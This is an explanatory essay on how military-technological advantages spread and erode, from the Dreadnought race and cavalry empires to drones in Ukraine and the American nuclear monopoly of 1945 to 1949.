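Critics have long argued that Britain threw away its own advantage, because HMS Dreadnought made Britain's many older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's. Germany now had fewer ships to catch up with. German naval laws of 1906 and 1908 raised the pace of building to three and then four large ships a year. After a public scare in 1909, Britain responded with a much larger programme, partly funded by new taxes. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Britain had effectively won the race almost as soon as it started.

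| Dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service, 1914 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |
| In service or under construction, 1914 | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |
| At the battle of Jutland, 1916 | 37 | 21 | 1.8 |

Tirpitz had aimed for two German ships to every three British, but in 1914 Germany had 17 in service to Britain's 29. Under Lanchester's square law, each German ship would have had to be about 2.9 times as effective as a British one for the fleets to be equally strong ((29 ÷ 17)²). Germany matched the design in about three years but never came close to Britain's numbers, because Britain could build faster and more cheaply and raise more money.

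Other countries bought dreadnoughts. Brazil ordered two from British yards and had the first in service in January 1910, years before France or Italy had one. That November the crews mutinied against flogging and turned the guns on Rio de Janeiro. Afterwards the government disabled the guns for a time because it no longer trusted its sailors. Brazil had the money for the new weapon but not the organisation, two requirements that Horowitz's theory distinguishes.

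### Why a stealth fighter is harder to copy

Germany's engineers could copy a battleship in three years partly because they already knew how to build guns, armour and engines. Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying has become much harder as weapons have grown more complex. They compare Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters, which are hard to detect by radar. China had advantages that imperial Germany lacked, including enormous foreign investment and trade and the ability to steal designs through hacking, so it should have caught up quickly if copying were now easy.

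In *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady 2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that stealing designs is not enough to copy an advanced weapon. A modern aircraft has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one of them, such as an impurity in a turbine blade, can destroy the aircraft. Stolen drawings may be out of date or leave out how to make a material. Much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers and skilled workers have learned it by experience and never written it down. It is spread across thousands of people, so kidnapping one chief designer would not help much.

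Suppose an aircraft has 100,000 essential parts, each independent of the others. If each part has a 99.999 percent chance of being sound, the chance that they all are is 37 percent (0.99999 raised to the power 100,000). If a copier achieves only 99.99 percent per part, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real aircraft have backup systems and many parts that can fail safely, but they show how a small difference in workmanship can make a complex machine much less reliable.

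China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before 2019. That year, Mauro Gilli said that China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines into its J-20 stealth fighter, so the barrier was not permanent. But overcoming it took China more than thirty years, much longer than Britain's advantage with *Dreadnought* lasted.

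The brothers applied their argument less successfully to drones. They told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away" because drones were vulnerable to simple countermeasures, were hard to make reliable, and depended on communications that most countries lacked. This reasonably described large drones that fly missions on the other side of the world. But cheap drones have few of those requirements, and by the brothers' own argument a simple weapon should spread quickly.

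### Drones from Nagorno-Karabakh to Iran

In *Future of Warfare*, his 2015 testimony to the US Senate, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described military competition as a cycle of innovations, countermeasures and counter-countermeasures. He added that even a small edge can lead to very different outcomes. Drone warfare since 2020 has gone through several such cycles.

In September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region that Armenians had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan had bought missile-carrying TB2 drones from Turkey and exploding drones from Israel. It also flew old, unpiloted biplanes over the front. Armenian air-defence crews revealed their positions by firing at the biplanes, and the drones then attacked the crews. Armenia lost well over a hundred tanks in 44 days and gave up much of the territory. The drones were only part of the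 reason Azerbaijan won, because it also had a much larger economy and army, and its infantry still had to take the key town of Shusha on foot.

Ukraine had the same Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and used them to destroy Russian vehicles and missile launchers in the first weeks. By the summer Russia had organised its air defences, and the drones, which were slow and the size of a light aircraft, could rarely survive near the front.

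Both armies then turned to small quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars each. The pilot wears video goggles, steers by radio and crashes the drone into its target. The usual counter was jamming, which drowns out the pilot's commands with radio noise. A radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target has a great advantage. If the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from an equally powerful jammer on the same frequency, the jammer is 100 times closer, so its signal reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly.

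Many Ukrainian drones can now get around jamming by guiding themselves over the last several hundred metres of the flight if they lose contact. Some long-range drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

Another solution is to replace the radio link with a thin glass fibre that the drone unwinds behind it. The fibre carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia began using these fibre-optic drones in the spring of 2024 and later attacked Ukrainian supply roads with them in large numbers. Ukraine soon produced its own. The reel adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the range, often to between 10 and 20 kilometres. Soldiers on both sides now hang nets over roads and carry shotguns to stop the drones.

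The dates below are approximate, because armies rarely announce when they first use a new method.

| New weapon | In use | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's Turkish drones | February 2022 | Organised Russian air defences, summer 2022 | 4–6 months |
| Small radio-controlled attack drones | Common by mid-2023 | Widespread jamming by early 2024 | 6–9 months |
| Russian fibre-optic drones | Spring 2024 | Ukrainian copies in quantity, early 2025 | 9–12 months |
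| Shahed long-range drones | September 2022 | Cheap interceptor drones in quantity, 2025 | About 3 years |

The Shahed is an Iranian exploding drone that Russia fired at Ukrainian cities and then manufactured by the tens of thousands. Air defences could shoot it down from the start, but often only with missiles that cost far more than the drone. Ukraine took much longer to find an affordable defence, using small, fast drones that ram the Shahed or explode beside it.

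The United States and its partners had the same difficulty in their war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, and Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Iran's attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. These figures come from Scharre's *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), which compares the costs of attack and defence.

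| Interceptor | Cost | Cost relative to a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 times |
| Coyote drone | $125,000 | 3.6 times |
| Merops drone | $15,000 | 0.4 times |

At $35,000 each, Iran's 4,400 drones would have cost $154 million, about as much as 38 Patriot missiles. Some recent estimates put the price of a Shahed as low as $7,000, in which case even the Merops interceptor would cost twice as much as its target. These comparisons leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. Firing a $4 million missile makes sense if it saves a $300 million radar aircraft, and the United States is far richer than Iran. But missiles take years to replace, and the United States used about half its Patriots in the war.

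### Do cheap drones level the field?

Scharre concludes that the United States cannot hold a lasting technical lead in drones or AI as it once did in stealth and precision weapons. Any country can buy the parts for a small drone, mostly from a commercial market that the Chinese company DJI dominates. He expects AI to spread in much the same way because Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. American forces used language models to choose and prioritise targets in Iran, and he thinks other armies will soon have similar tools.

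The Iran war supports part of this view. Iran, a much weaker country, hit bases and aircraft that American air power would once have kept safe, and by June the United States had not achieved its aims. But Iran could not stop the American strikes or conquer anything with its drones. Cheap drones have made it harder for a strong state to win without heavy losses, but they have not made the two sides equal.

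Ukraine may also be a poor guide to other wars. Justin Bronk argued in Foreign Affairs that small drones do so well there because neither side controls the air and both lost much of their armour early on. That left small groups of infantry attacking fixed lines through minefields, which is ideal for short-range drones. An air force that could freely bomb drone workshops and pilots might face far fewer drones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that much is changing but avoids calling it revolutionary.

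If everyone can get the weapon, the advantage goes to whoever learns to use it first. Britain invented the aircraft carrier but put its naval aircraft under the air force between the world wars, and it fell behind Japan and the United States. Scharre cites research by Biddle on land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart, so something other than a large technical lead must have decided most of those wars.

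The American armed forces now face the same organisational problem with drones. Their 2023 Replicator programme was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. Ukraine, with an economy less than a hundredth the size of America's, makes about four million drones a year. The Pentagon has committed more than $1 billion to building 340,000 by 2027, about as many as Ukraine makes in a month.

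## How new weapons changed the size and number of states

Even after rivals have copied a weapon and the first owner has lost its lead, the weapon can leave fewer and larger states. It can extend the area a ruler is able to police. If foot soldiers can get 50 kilometres from the capital in two days and riders can get 100, a ruler with riders can police four times the area, because area grows with the square of distance. A weapon can also raise the cost of defence beyond what small states can pay. If the cheapest adequate defence costs 100,000 coins a year and each household can pay one coin, a state with fewer than 100,000 households has to join its neighbours, submit to one of them or risk conquest.

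Four or more chiefdoms shared the Hawaiian islands when James Cook's ships arrived in 1778. Kamehameha, a chief on the largest island, acquired Western guns and by 1810 ruled the whole archipelago. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), a study of why societies grew so large, includes Hawaii as one of its examples. But Māori tribes bought muskets in the same period, and none of them united New Zealand.

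### Cavalry and the largest empires

Most of the statistical work on this mechanism concerns cavalry. *Mapping the Spread of Mounted Warfare* (Turchin, Currie and Turner, 2016) dates the start of mounted warfare to about 1000 BCE, the midpoint of a period from 1200 to 800 BCE when riders on the western steppe learned to control horses in battle. The paper counts a region as having mounted warfare only once riders made up at least 5 percent of its army. By that rule, mounted warfare had spread across the whole Eurasian steppe by the eighth century BCE, to Persia and Greece by the sixth, and to northern China by the fourth.

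These dates are rough. At the battle of Qarqar in Syria in 853 BCE, one side had 2,000 horsemen, 4,000 chariots, 1,000 camels and 55,000 foot soldiers. Even if each chariot and camel carried only one man, horsemen made up about 3 percent of that army, below the 5 percent threshold. Sullivan (2025), in *The First Cavalries in the Ancient Near East*, still calls the origins of cavalry "murky".

In the 2022 study, the largest states grew in steps, each of which followed a change in warfare.

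| Change in warfare | Spread from about | Largest states afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze weapons | 3000 BCE | First states over 100,000 km² |
| Chariots and composite bows | Second millennium BCE | About ten times larger; Egypt passed 1 million km² |
| Cavalry and iron | 1000 BCE | Over 3 million km² |
| Effective guns | 1400s | European colonial empires, larger still |

Very large empires appeared in each major region of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry reached it. The largest territories then typically stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, although the Mongol Empire covered about 24 million by the usual estimate.

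The researchers tested 17 possible causes of larger and more complex societies, including trade, irrigation, religion and class conflict, in more than 100,000 combinations. They used Seshat, the databank behind *Rise of the war machines*. Only farming and warfare had consistent effects, and the joint spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest. Their equation for the size of a society one century later is:

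S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C

S is the society's present size, measured by a score that combines population, territory and largest city. Each extra point means roughly a tenfold increase. A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since farming began, and C rises from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry arrive. The negative term slows growth as a society gets larger.

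Suppose a society has farmed for 5,000 years, harvests two tonnes per hectare and has levelled off at a score of 5.28. If iron and cavalry then arrive, its score rises to 6.16 over the next four centuries, which makes it about 7.5 times as large (10 to the power 0.88).

The equation predicted about 90 percent of the variation in data that the researchers had held back. Much of that success is because a society that is large in one century tends to be large in the next. Without this carry-over, the causes in the models for size and complexity still accounted for 58 to 71 percent of the variation.

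People without states invented mounted warfare, and Turchin and colleagues found in their study of military technology that a state's size did not predict its later weapons. Cavalry is therefore unlikely to have originated because states were already strong and could afford it, though a rich state could still buy more horses than a poor one.

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) used an earlier simulation to try to reproduce the map of empires from the spread of weapons. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide and began with an independent community in every farming square. Military technology spread outward from the edge of the steppe. Communities occasionally gained institutions that help large groups cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy, but usually lost them because they took resources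 to maintain. Larger and more cooperative states were more likely to win wars, and better weapons made a defeated square more likely to adopt the winner's institutions.

The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where large states stood between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, but only 16 percent without the spread of military technology. It also matched the historical record poorly when the technology started in random places, so closeness to the steppe matters. But anything else that spread from the steppe by the same routes and had the same effect would fit the record equally well.

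### Other explanations for large empires

Horses also carried messages. *More People, Fewer States*, a 2024 book on the history of empire sizes, attributes much of Persia's growth to mounted messengers in its chapter *Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)*. The Persian kings replaced running messengers with relays of riders and split power in the provinces between several officials. If a king needs to hear of a revolt within ten days, doubling the speed of messages doubles the distance he can supervise and quadruples the area. Cavalry and mounted messengers arrived at around the same time, so a correlation between horses and large empires does not show how much of the effect came from conquest and how much from administration.

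Farmland may also explain part of the pattern. *Spread of the cycles* accepts that war favoured larger states but traces China's early unity to one large, fertile region in the north. Mountains and other barriers divide Europe's best farmland.

The Incas built an empire of more than a million square kilometres without horses. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Incas had llamas to carry loads, whereas the Aztecs moved everything on foot and controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. The historian Walter Scheidel (2026) objects in *Toward a New Universal History?* that llamas do little to explain such a large and varied empire.

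Rome and China were short of horses too. Turchin argues in *The Pivot of History* that they raised huge infantry armies to counter mounted enemies, so cavalry indirectly made both states larger. This is plausible for China, which bordered the steppe, but less convincing for Rome, which won most of its empire from Carthage, the Greek kingdoms and the Gauls. The theory is also hard to disprove, because it credits cavalry for both mounted and infantry empires.

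Estimates of empires' sizes are uncertain. Turchin listed 64 states that reached a million square kilometres before 1800, more than 90 percent of them in or beside the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) questions an entry that gives the Medes of ancient Iran 2.8 million square kilometres in about 585 BCE. Some historians doubt that the Medes had an empire at all. One bad entry would not overturn the pattern, but this one comes early in the age of cavalry, when the timing matters most.

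Some steppe states may have formed without much conquest. *Modeling environmental variability and network formation among pastoral nomadic households* cites archaeologists who found few signs of violence before the rise of the Xiongnu, the first great steppe power on China's border. They think networks of herding families gradually joined together.

Cavalry may have made empires larger but also harder to govern. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith, 2025) covers more than 300 Eurasian dynasties between 1000 and 1799. Cavalry armies needed a proven adult commander, so dynasties near the steppe often let relatives fight for the throne. Rulers reigned for about 15 years on average where sons normally succeeded their fathers and about 6 years elsewhere. Reigns were about 50 percent longer 2,000 kilometres from the steppe than near it. Smith argues that rulers with short, insecure reigns had less chance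 to build up taxation and administration.

### Kumagai's test

In *The Horse, Battles, and the State* (2022), the economist Motohiro Kumagai tried to separate the effect of cavalry from everything else that helps states form. Kumagai looked for "instruments", conditions that affected when a region got cavalry but had no other influence on its states. One is distance from Tell el-Ajjul in the Gaza Strip, where archaeologists found the oldest known metal bit, the mouthpiece a rider uses to steer a horse. The other is an index of how well the climate suits wild horses, set to zero wherever horses did not live in prehistoric times. Kumagai used both to predict when each region got cavalry, then compared the predicted dates with the number of years the region had been under a state.

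In this comparison, regions that got cavalry nine or ten centuries earlier had about 1,120 more years of state history by 1500. That is suspiciously large because it implies more than one extra year of statehood for each extra year of cavalry. The margin of error is wide, and an analysis with a finer map and more controls gives about 570 years. Kumagai found the link from 500 BCE to 1500 CE but not before or after, which fits the period when cavalry mattered most. In Eurasia and Africa, battles became more common only after cavalry arrived.

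Distance from Gaza is a debatable instrument. The bit from Tell el-Ajjul dates from the fifteenth century BCE, in the age of chariots, and Turchin, Currie and Turner place the first bits suited to mounted warfare in the Caucasus about five centuries later. Gaza also lies between Egypt and Mesopotamia, so writing and methods of government may have spread outward along the same routes. Kumagai partly answers this second objection by showing that distance from Gaza did not predict population or cities in 2000 BCE, and that the result holds after controlling for distance to several ancient capitals.

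The Americas offered a natural experiment because they had no horses for thousands of years until Europeans brought them. Kumagai compared 27 present-day American countries every half-century from 1000 BCE and found that state development rose much more after 1500 where the climate suited horses. But Europeans also brought guns, diseases and colonial governments. Kumagai left out the controls for each period that usually remove changes affecting every country at once, because they would have absorbed most of the change. The result therefore cannot show that horses caused the rise.

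A second American test of battles does include these controls. In a typical half-century, about 0.2 percent of the map squares had a recorded battle, and a clearly better climate for horses raised the chance of one by 0.9 percentage points. This is better evidence, although Europeans may also have preferred to settle, fight and keep records in those climates.

Kumagai's main results concern how long a region had a state, not how large the state was. They support the claim that cavalry encouraged states to form, but they do not show that cavalry produced large empires. They also do not show whether small states merged for protection or were conquered.

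### The Comanche

Horses helped the Comanche expand across the southern Great Plains. Horses spread north from Mexico in the seventeenth century, especially after the Pueblo people drove the Spaniards out of New Mexico in 1680. The Comanche, until then a small group of hunters on foot, moved south onto the Plains around 1700. On horseback they could follow the bison herds, gather warriors from distant camps and strike before an enemy could prepare. Their Apache rivals grew crops beside rivers, which made them easy to find, and by the middle of the eighteenth century the Comanche had pushed most of them off the southern Plains.

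By the late eighteenth century the Comanche dominated perhaps 600,000 square kilometres, and their raids reached far into Texas and later Mexico. Smallpox repeatedly killed large numbers of them, and they replaced some of their losses by adopting captives and other newcomers. They traded horses and hides for French guns, iron arrowheads and knives, although Turchin writes that they had neither guns nor steel and that horses were enough. Bows remained the better weapon on horseback, because a rider could shoot several arrows in the time it took to reload a musket.

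The Comanche case is stronger evidence than a correlation in one respect, because the horses came from outside and the Comanche became dominant within decades of getting them. But many other Plains peoples got horses and did not achieve the same dominance. The southern Plains had mild winters, so horse herds could grow larger there than further north, and the Comanche were close to Spanish ranches they could raid. They controlled a large area without forming a large state. They had no single ruler or tax collectors, and consisted of several independent groups that cooperated when it suited them.

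Comanche dominance lasted about a century. From the 1840s, drought, disease and overhunting reduced both the Comanche population and the bison herds, while American settlers arrived in far greater numbers. Repeating firearms removed the archer's advantage in rate of fire. In September 1874, American cavalry captured a camp in Palo Duro Canyon in Texas and killed more than 1,000 horses. The last free Comanche surrendered the next year.

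### Gunpowder and the military revolution

Many historians credit gunpowder with producing larger states in Europe. Michael Roberts argued that a military revolution took place between 1560 and 1660. Geoffrey Parker later shifted the emphasis from tactics to the bastion fortress. He argued that besiegers needed more men to surround a bastioned town, and defenders needed more men to hold many such towns. Rulers had to raise taxes and employ officials to pay for the troops and fortresses, and those who could not lost territory to those who could.

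According to Parker, Spain's army grew from about 20,000 soldiers in the 1470s to 300,000 in the 1630s, and France's grew from 40,000 in the 1470s to 400,000 around 1700. Smith places Parker in a wider school that follows the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". By Tilly's count, Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

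The timing fits this explanation badly. France had a permanent tax and a standing army by 1445, decades before anyone built a bastion. Jeremy Black argues that armies grew most after 1660, when rulers had already strengthened their control, so strong states may have produced large armies rather than the reverse. Germany still had around 300 separate territories in the 1790s, more than two and a half centuries after bastions became common. Much of the fall in Tilly's count came with Napoleon and the unification of Italy and Germany.

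Historians also dispute the link between fortresses and the size of armies. John Lynn found that French besieging armies did not grow much after bastions appeared. France's total army grew because the country had more people and money and fought on several fronts at once. Fortresses could also protect small states, as they protected the Dutch during their revolt against Spain. Many large states grew through marriage, and Smith cites research suggesting that inheritance by a single son helped rulers combine territories without war. The Habsburg emperor Charles V inherited Spain, the Netherlands and southern Italy.

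Gunpowder probably made survival more expensive for states, and war and taxation then reinforced each other. Europe's history cannot show how much states would have consolidated without bastions. Bastions dominated European warfare for nearly three centuries, until the larger armies of the Napoleonic era could leave some troops to watch a fortress while the rest marched past. The overseas empires that guns and ships had helped to build mostly broke up between 1945 and 1975. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, so more powerful weapons do not always lead to fewer states.

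### The end of steppe power

Firearms did not quickly end the threat from mounted armies. *Wild horses* (2025) describes how the Manchus conquered Ming China in 1644 and how Crimean Tatar horsemen joined an uprising in 1648 that badly weakened Poland-Lithuania. Both defenders had guns. But the Manchus were not typical nomads, since they came from the forests and farmland north-east of China and their army included Chinese soldiers and cannon.

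Early muskets had limited value against steppe nomads, who could avoid a slow army and obtain guns themselves. The Dzungars, the last great steppe power in Central Asia, cast cannon in the early eighteenth century with help from a Swedish prisoner. Population alone does not explain the change either, because China had outnumbered the Mongols by about a hundred to one in the thirteenth century and still lost.

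Supply mattered more, as the historian Peter Perdue argues. If an army can carry 60 days of food, it must turn back after 30, and at 20 kilometres a day it can get only 600 kilometres from its base. Nomads can escape by moving their herds further away. A stocked granary at 600 kilometres lets the army go twice as far. China's Manchu rulers, the Qing dynasty, built lines of these granaries towards Central Asia and paid for them with the taxes of around 200 million people.

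The Qing destroyed the Dzungar state between 1755 and 1759. The Dzungars were already fighting a civil war, some of their leaders had changed sides, and smallpox killed a large share of the population. Treaties between China and Russia in 1689 and 1727 had also left them less room to retreat or find allies.

Russia advanced more slowly from the west. Crimean Tatars burned Moscow in 1571, and Russian armies that marched on Crimea in 1687 and 1689 turned back for lack of water and grass. Russia extended its lines of forts, settled farmers behind them and annexed Crimea in 1783. Mounted raiders from the steppe first attacked the Middle East in the late eighth century BCE, so their military power lasted nearly 2,500 years, and Chinese armies had guns for about the last 500 of them.

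## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb gave the United States a far larger technological edge than horses or guns gave any army. On 6 August 1945 one American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one bomb, and no other country could do the same for the next four years. Yet the United States did not turn this lead into domination. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Mao Zedong's armies won most of the civil war in China.

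### Bombs, aircraft and crews

The American stockpile was tiny at first. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures than the official ones released by the Department of Energy (1993). According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces thought they would need 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and both counts stay well below that number.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Readiness |
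|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 46 B-29 bombers modified to carry them |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 23 modified bombers; nobody able to assemble a bomb after September |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | First field exercise, in November |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | About 60 modified bombers |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | First mass-produced bomb |

The nine bombs in the American stockpile in 1946 were stored as parts, and a team of 39 scientists needed more than two days to put one together, according to *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, an official history by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Those scientists left the programme after the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in the summer of 1946, and for six to eight months the United States could not have assembled a bomb. "We were plain bluffing," recalled Colonel Gilbert Dorland, who was in charge of the stockpile.

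Dorland's soldiers learned to assemble bombs largely from manuals. In spring 1948, as tension rose over Berlin, most of them were at Enewetak in the Pacific for another series of tests, and only one skeleton group stayed in New Mexico. At two days per bomb, that group would have needed 100 days to assemble 50. The tests led to a bomb that used less nuclear material and was easier to build. Sandia's *Final Eval Report Mk IV Mod 0 FM Bomb* (1949) estimated that a crew could check the new model in under two hours and insert its nuclear core in flight in another half hour. The same work on the old model took at least eight hours.

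The modified B-29s could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States, so they needed bases abroad. Their crews would have had to find targets by radar at night, and Weapons and Warfare reports that they could not guarantee to drop a bomb within one or two miles of the target. If half of the bombers had got through and half of those had dropped their bombs close enough, the 50 bombs of 1948 would have destroyed 12 or 13 targets.

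The Soviet army, meanwhile, could have marched into western Europe. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. In early 1948 it had little more than two divisions in reserve and could send only one of them to Europe quickly. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions. Historians now think only about a third of these, or almost 60, were near full strength.

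### The Soviet bomb arrives early

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft detected radioactivity from the test, and President Harry Truman announced the explosion to the public on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949).

American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did. In October 1946 analysts at what became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. Anyone who believed the mid-1953 date expected the monopoly to last about eight years, twice as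 long as it did, and so had less reason to hurry.

The analysts thought the Soviet Union had too little uranium. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which did not include deposits the Soviets were already mining in the Urals. They also had evidence of a larger supply. In January 1947 an informant at a German chemical plant reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and 30 tons a month was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noticed that the report conflicted with the surveys, but they trusted the surveys.

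They also based their estimates of Soviet progress on how long the American project had taken. But Soviet scientists had help from spies, published American reports and captured German specialists, and they already knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had spent years and some $2 billion finding out.

### The Baruch Plan and the Berlin blockade

The United States first tried to trade its monopoly for international control. In early 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later ran the American atomic programme, proposed an international authority to supervise every stage of making atomic weapons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the group wanted the authority to be a leader in atomic research, because mere inspectors would not know enough to recognise a new danger.

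Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations that June. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators, which no Security Council member could veto. The United States would destroy its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build any (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union replied with a plan to ban and destroy all atomic weapons at once, without inspections and with the veto intact.

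In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's version, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that the Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

Each country wanted the other to take the first risk. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs, while the Soviet Union would have had none and would already have shown its factories to foreign inspectors. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way to check whether Stalin was building his own. A softer American offer might have got further, but probably not much, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and would not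 accept real inspection.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air. In July the United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain and let the press describe them as "atomic-capable". None of them could carry an atomic bomb, and the bombers that could stayed in the United States. Stalin probably knew from his spies how few atomic bombs the United States had.

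The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, ten months after the bombers arrived. By then the airlift had brought in more than 1.4 million tons of supplies, which explains the Soviet retreat better than the bombers do. The bomb may still have helped, because fear of an atomic war could be one reason Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the transport planes.

### The case for preventive war

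Some people thought the United States should attack, or threaten to attack, before its lead disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that America should press the Soviet Union to accept international control, and that war would be justified if the Soviets refused. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a public speech starting a war to compel peace. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech and suspended Anderson.

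TIME's *War Now?* (1950) set out the argument for an early war with the Soviet Union. According to this argument, American superiority would never be greater than it was then. Even if the United States kept making more bombs each month than the Soviet Union, the extra bombs would mean little once each country had enough to ruin the other. An inevitable war, the argument went, would therefore be less terrible if it came soon.

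This argument depends on how likely the later war is. Suppose a war now would kill 5 million people and a later one would kill 50 million. Attacking now would save lives on average only if the chance of the later war were above 10 percent (5 ÷ 50). The attack would also have to remove the danger for good. Bombs could destroy Soviet laboratories but not what Soviet scientists knew, so the United States would have had to occupy the largest country in the world or attack it again every few years.

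The military case was weak even without an occupation. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and would not seriously hinder a Soviet advance into western Europe. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, reached much the same conclusion even though the stockpile had grown.

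The Soviet Union would have responded to an American attack by invading Western Europe, so the allies whose air bases the bombers needed had good reason to object. *NSC 68* also warned that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman said in a broadcast in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The historian Gian Gentile finds that support for preventive war was widespread among military planners after 1945, but that its supporters often wrote about it cryptically because it offended the American ideal of never striking first. The documents may therefore understate how many planners favoured it.

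### The record of nuclear threats

Berlin suggests that a nuclear threat may be more useful for keeping what a country has than for gaining something new. Political scientists call the first use deterrence and the second compellence. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) tested compellence on more than 200 threats from 1918 to 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force.

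*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, from the Arms Control Association, reviews the book that grew out of this work and gives the main results for 210 threats.

| State making the threat | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Any state with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Any state without them | 32% |
| Nuclear state against a non-nuclear one | 16% |

Nuclear states succeeded only ten times, which implies that they made about 50 of the threats (10 ÷ 0.20). With so few cases, the 12-point gap between the first two rows has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The figures do suggest that a large benefit is unlikely, if the threats in each group were otherwise alike.

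Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by looking at how threats work. A state can threaten to take what it wants by force, or to punish its opponent with little harm to itself. An atomic bomb is poorly suited to both, because it ruins whatever it hits and its use would horrify allies and neutral countries. A government whose survival is at stake might accept those consequences, but one trying to win a concession rarely faces such danger, so its opponent doubts that it would carry out the attack. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this "nuclear skepticism theory" in *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, the book's concluding chapter.

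Matthew Kroenig reached a different result in the same issue of the journal. He reports on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that states with larger arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win crises. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Kroenig counted who came out ahead in a crisis, whether or not anyone had made an explicit demand, and a state can win a crisis by resisting a demand.

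Another article on Duck of Minerva objects that success rates cannot measure power, because strong states may ask for more. If strong states demand 90 percent of a disputed territory, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time, their success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much on average (45 percent against 15). In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley adds that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and that some results may depend on which state the researchers label the challenger, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

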